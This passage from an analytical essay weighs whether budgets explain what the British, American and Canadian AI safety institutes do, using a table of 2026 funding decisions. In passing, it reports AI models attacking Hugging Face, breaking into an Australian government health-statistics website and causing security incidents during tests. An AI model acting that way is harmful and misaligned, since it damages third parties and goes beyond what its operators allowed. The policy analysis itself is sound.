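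The largest sum for safety went outside the institute. In September Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said Canada was investing C$150 million in Yoshua Bengio's effort to build safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). This is three times the sum for the institute's expansion. It doesn't count towards the institute's core function, but it suggests that the government still preferred to back its leading academics when it had more to spend.

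Even a successful Canadian testing team would be imperfect evidence that budgets explain what institutes do, because the government announced the money and the evaluations together. The new funding for academics also complicates the claim about academic hubs, because Canada's hubs changed while the institute's budget grew.

### Demand after the incidents of 2026

Several AI failures in 2026 gave governments a new reason to want testing, whatever their budgets. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. News emerged in September that another OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during tests.

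These events could lead a government to raise an institute's budget, or lead ministers and companies to make more use of the staff it already had. The dates help to distinguish these two effects.

| Date | Decision about money | Sum | OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | British Spending Review | £240m | Later |
| June 2026 | Canadian AI strategy | C$50m | Later |
| June 2026 | American House committee approves a bill | US$20m a year, if it becomes law | Later |
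| October 2026 | British Budget | £120m | Earlier |
| December 2026 | Canadian research on cyber defence | C$2m | Earlier |

Before the disclosure, the British institute had already grown to more than 100 technical staff, the American centre had carried out its first 40 evaluations and Canada had promised transparent evaluations, so the summer's incidents cannot explain these developments. Earlier events might explain them. Anthropic had announced that spring that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, which could have influenced the decisions in Ottawa and Washington in June.

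In Washington, the attack made existing calls to increase the centre's funding more urgent. In June, the House science committee had unanimously approved a bill that would double the centre's yearly funding to US$20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had also proposed an amendment to provide US$100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre needed, while Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a rule that limits such increases. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte told a hearing that the attack showed how urgent the centre's work was.

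In November the centre's yearly allocation was still US$10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, ABC News reported. Demand for testing had risen, but funding had not. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expected that even US$20 million would let the centre do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". In his view, money affects how much work an institute does more than what kind of work it does.

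Britain's £120 million fits the timing of the incidents better. The government announced it on 24 October, two days after companies and governments shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days is too short to put together a budget package, so the PHP emergency can hardly have prompted it, but the summer's attacks could have. A report from the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, linked the money to those attacks. The government itself gave a more general explanation, mentioning cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

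The British institute received less than a third of the £415 million the government assigned to AI security. The rest went to work on biological threats, automated cyber defences and a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Ministers evidently wanted protection from attacks at least as much as better knowledge of AI models.

Canada responded mainly by funding research. On 3 December Solomon announced C$2 million for the institute to study cyber defence and the security of AI agents, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Officials probably did not design the programme in those few days, but the attack gave the minister a good occasion to announce it.

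In all three countries, the response largely followed the institute's existing work. British ministers gave testers more money for testing, NIST published guidance on handling incidents, and the Canadian government paid for research. The worry was similar in each country, so it can't explain why the countries responded differently. The institutes' existing staff and habits are a more likely explanation. However, three responses are a small sample, and the American centre may have done a lot of testing in private.

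Such habits also limit what researchers can learn about an institute's founding from its later history. By 2026 the British institute had tools, access agreements and a large technical team, so it was the obvious place to send money for tests, regardless of whether ministers had first chosen testing because of Sunak's fears, the £100 million or DeepMind's presence in London. AI models also became much more capable over the same years, which gave every institute more to test, so it is hard to attribute any increase in testing to money alone.

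A sharp cut would be more informative than another increase because it would force a government to choose which work to keep. If British ministers halved the budget and the institute ended its grants but kept its testers, that would be good evidence that testing did not depend on having the largest budget. The budget claim would look much stronger if the institute instead dismissed the testers and kept the grants. None of the three governments is known to have made a cut of that size.
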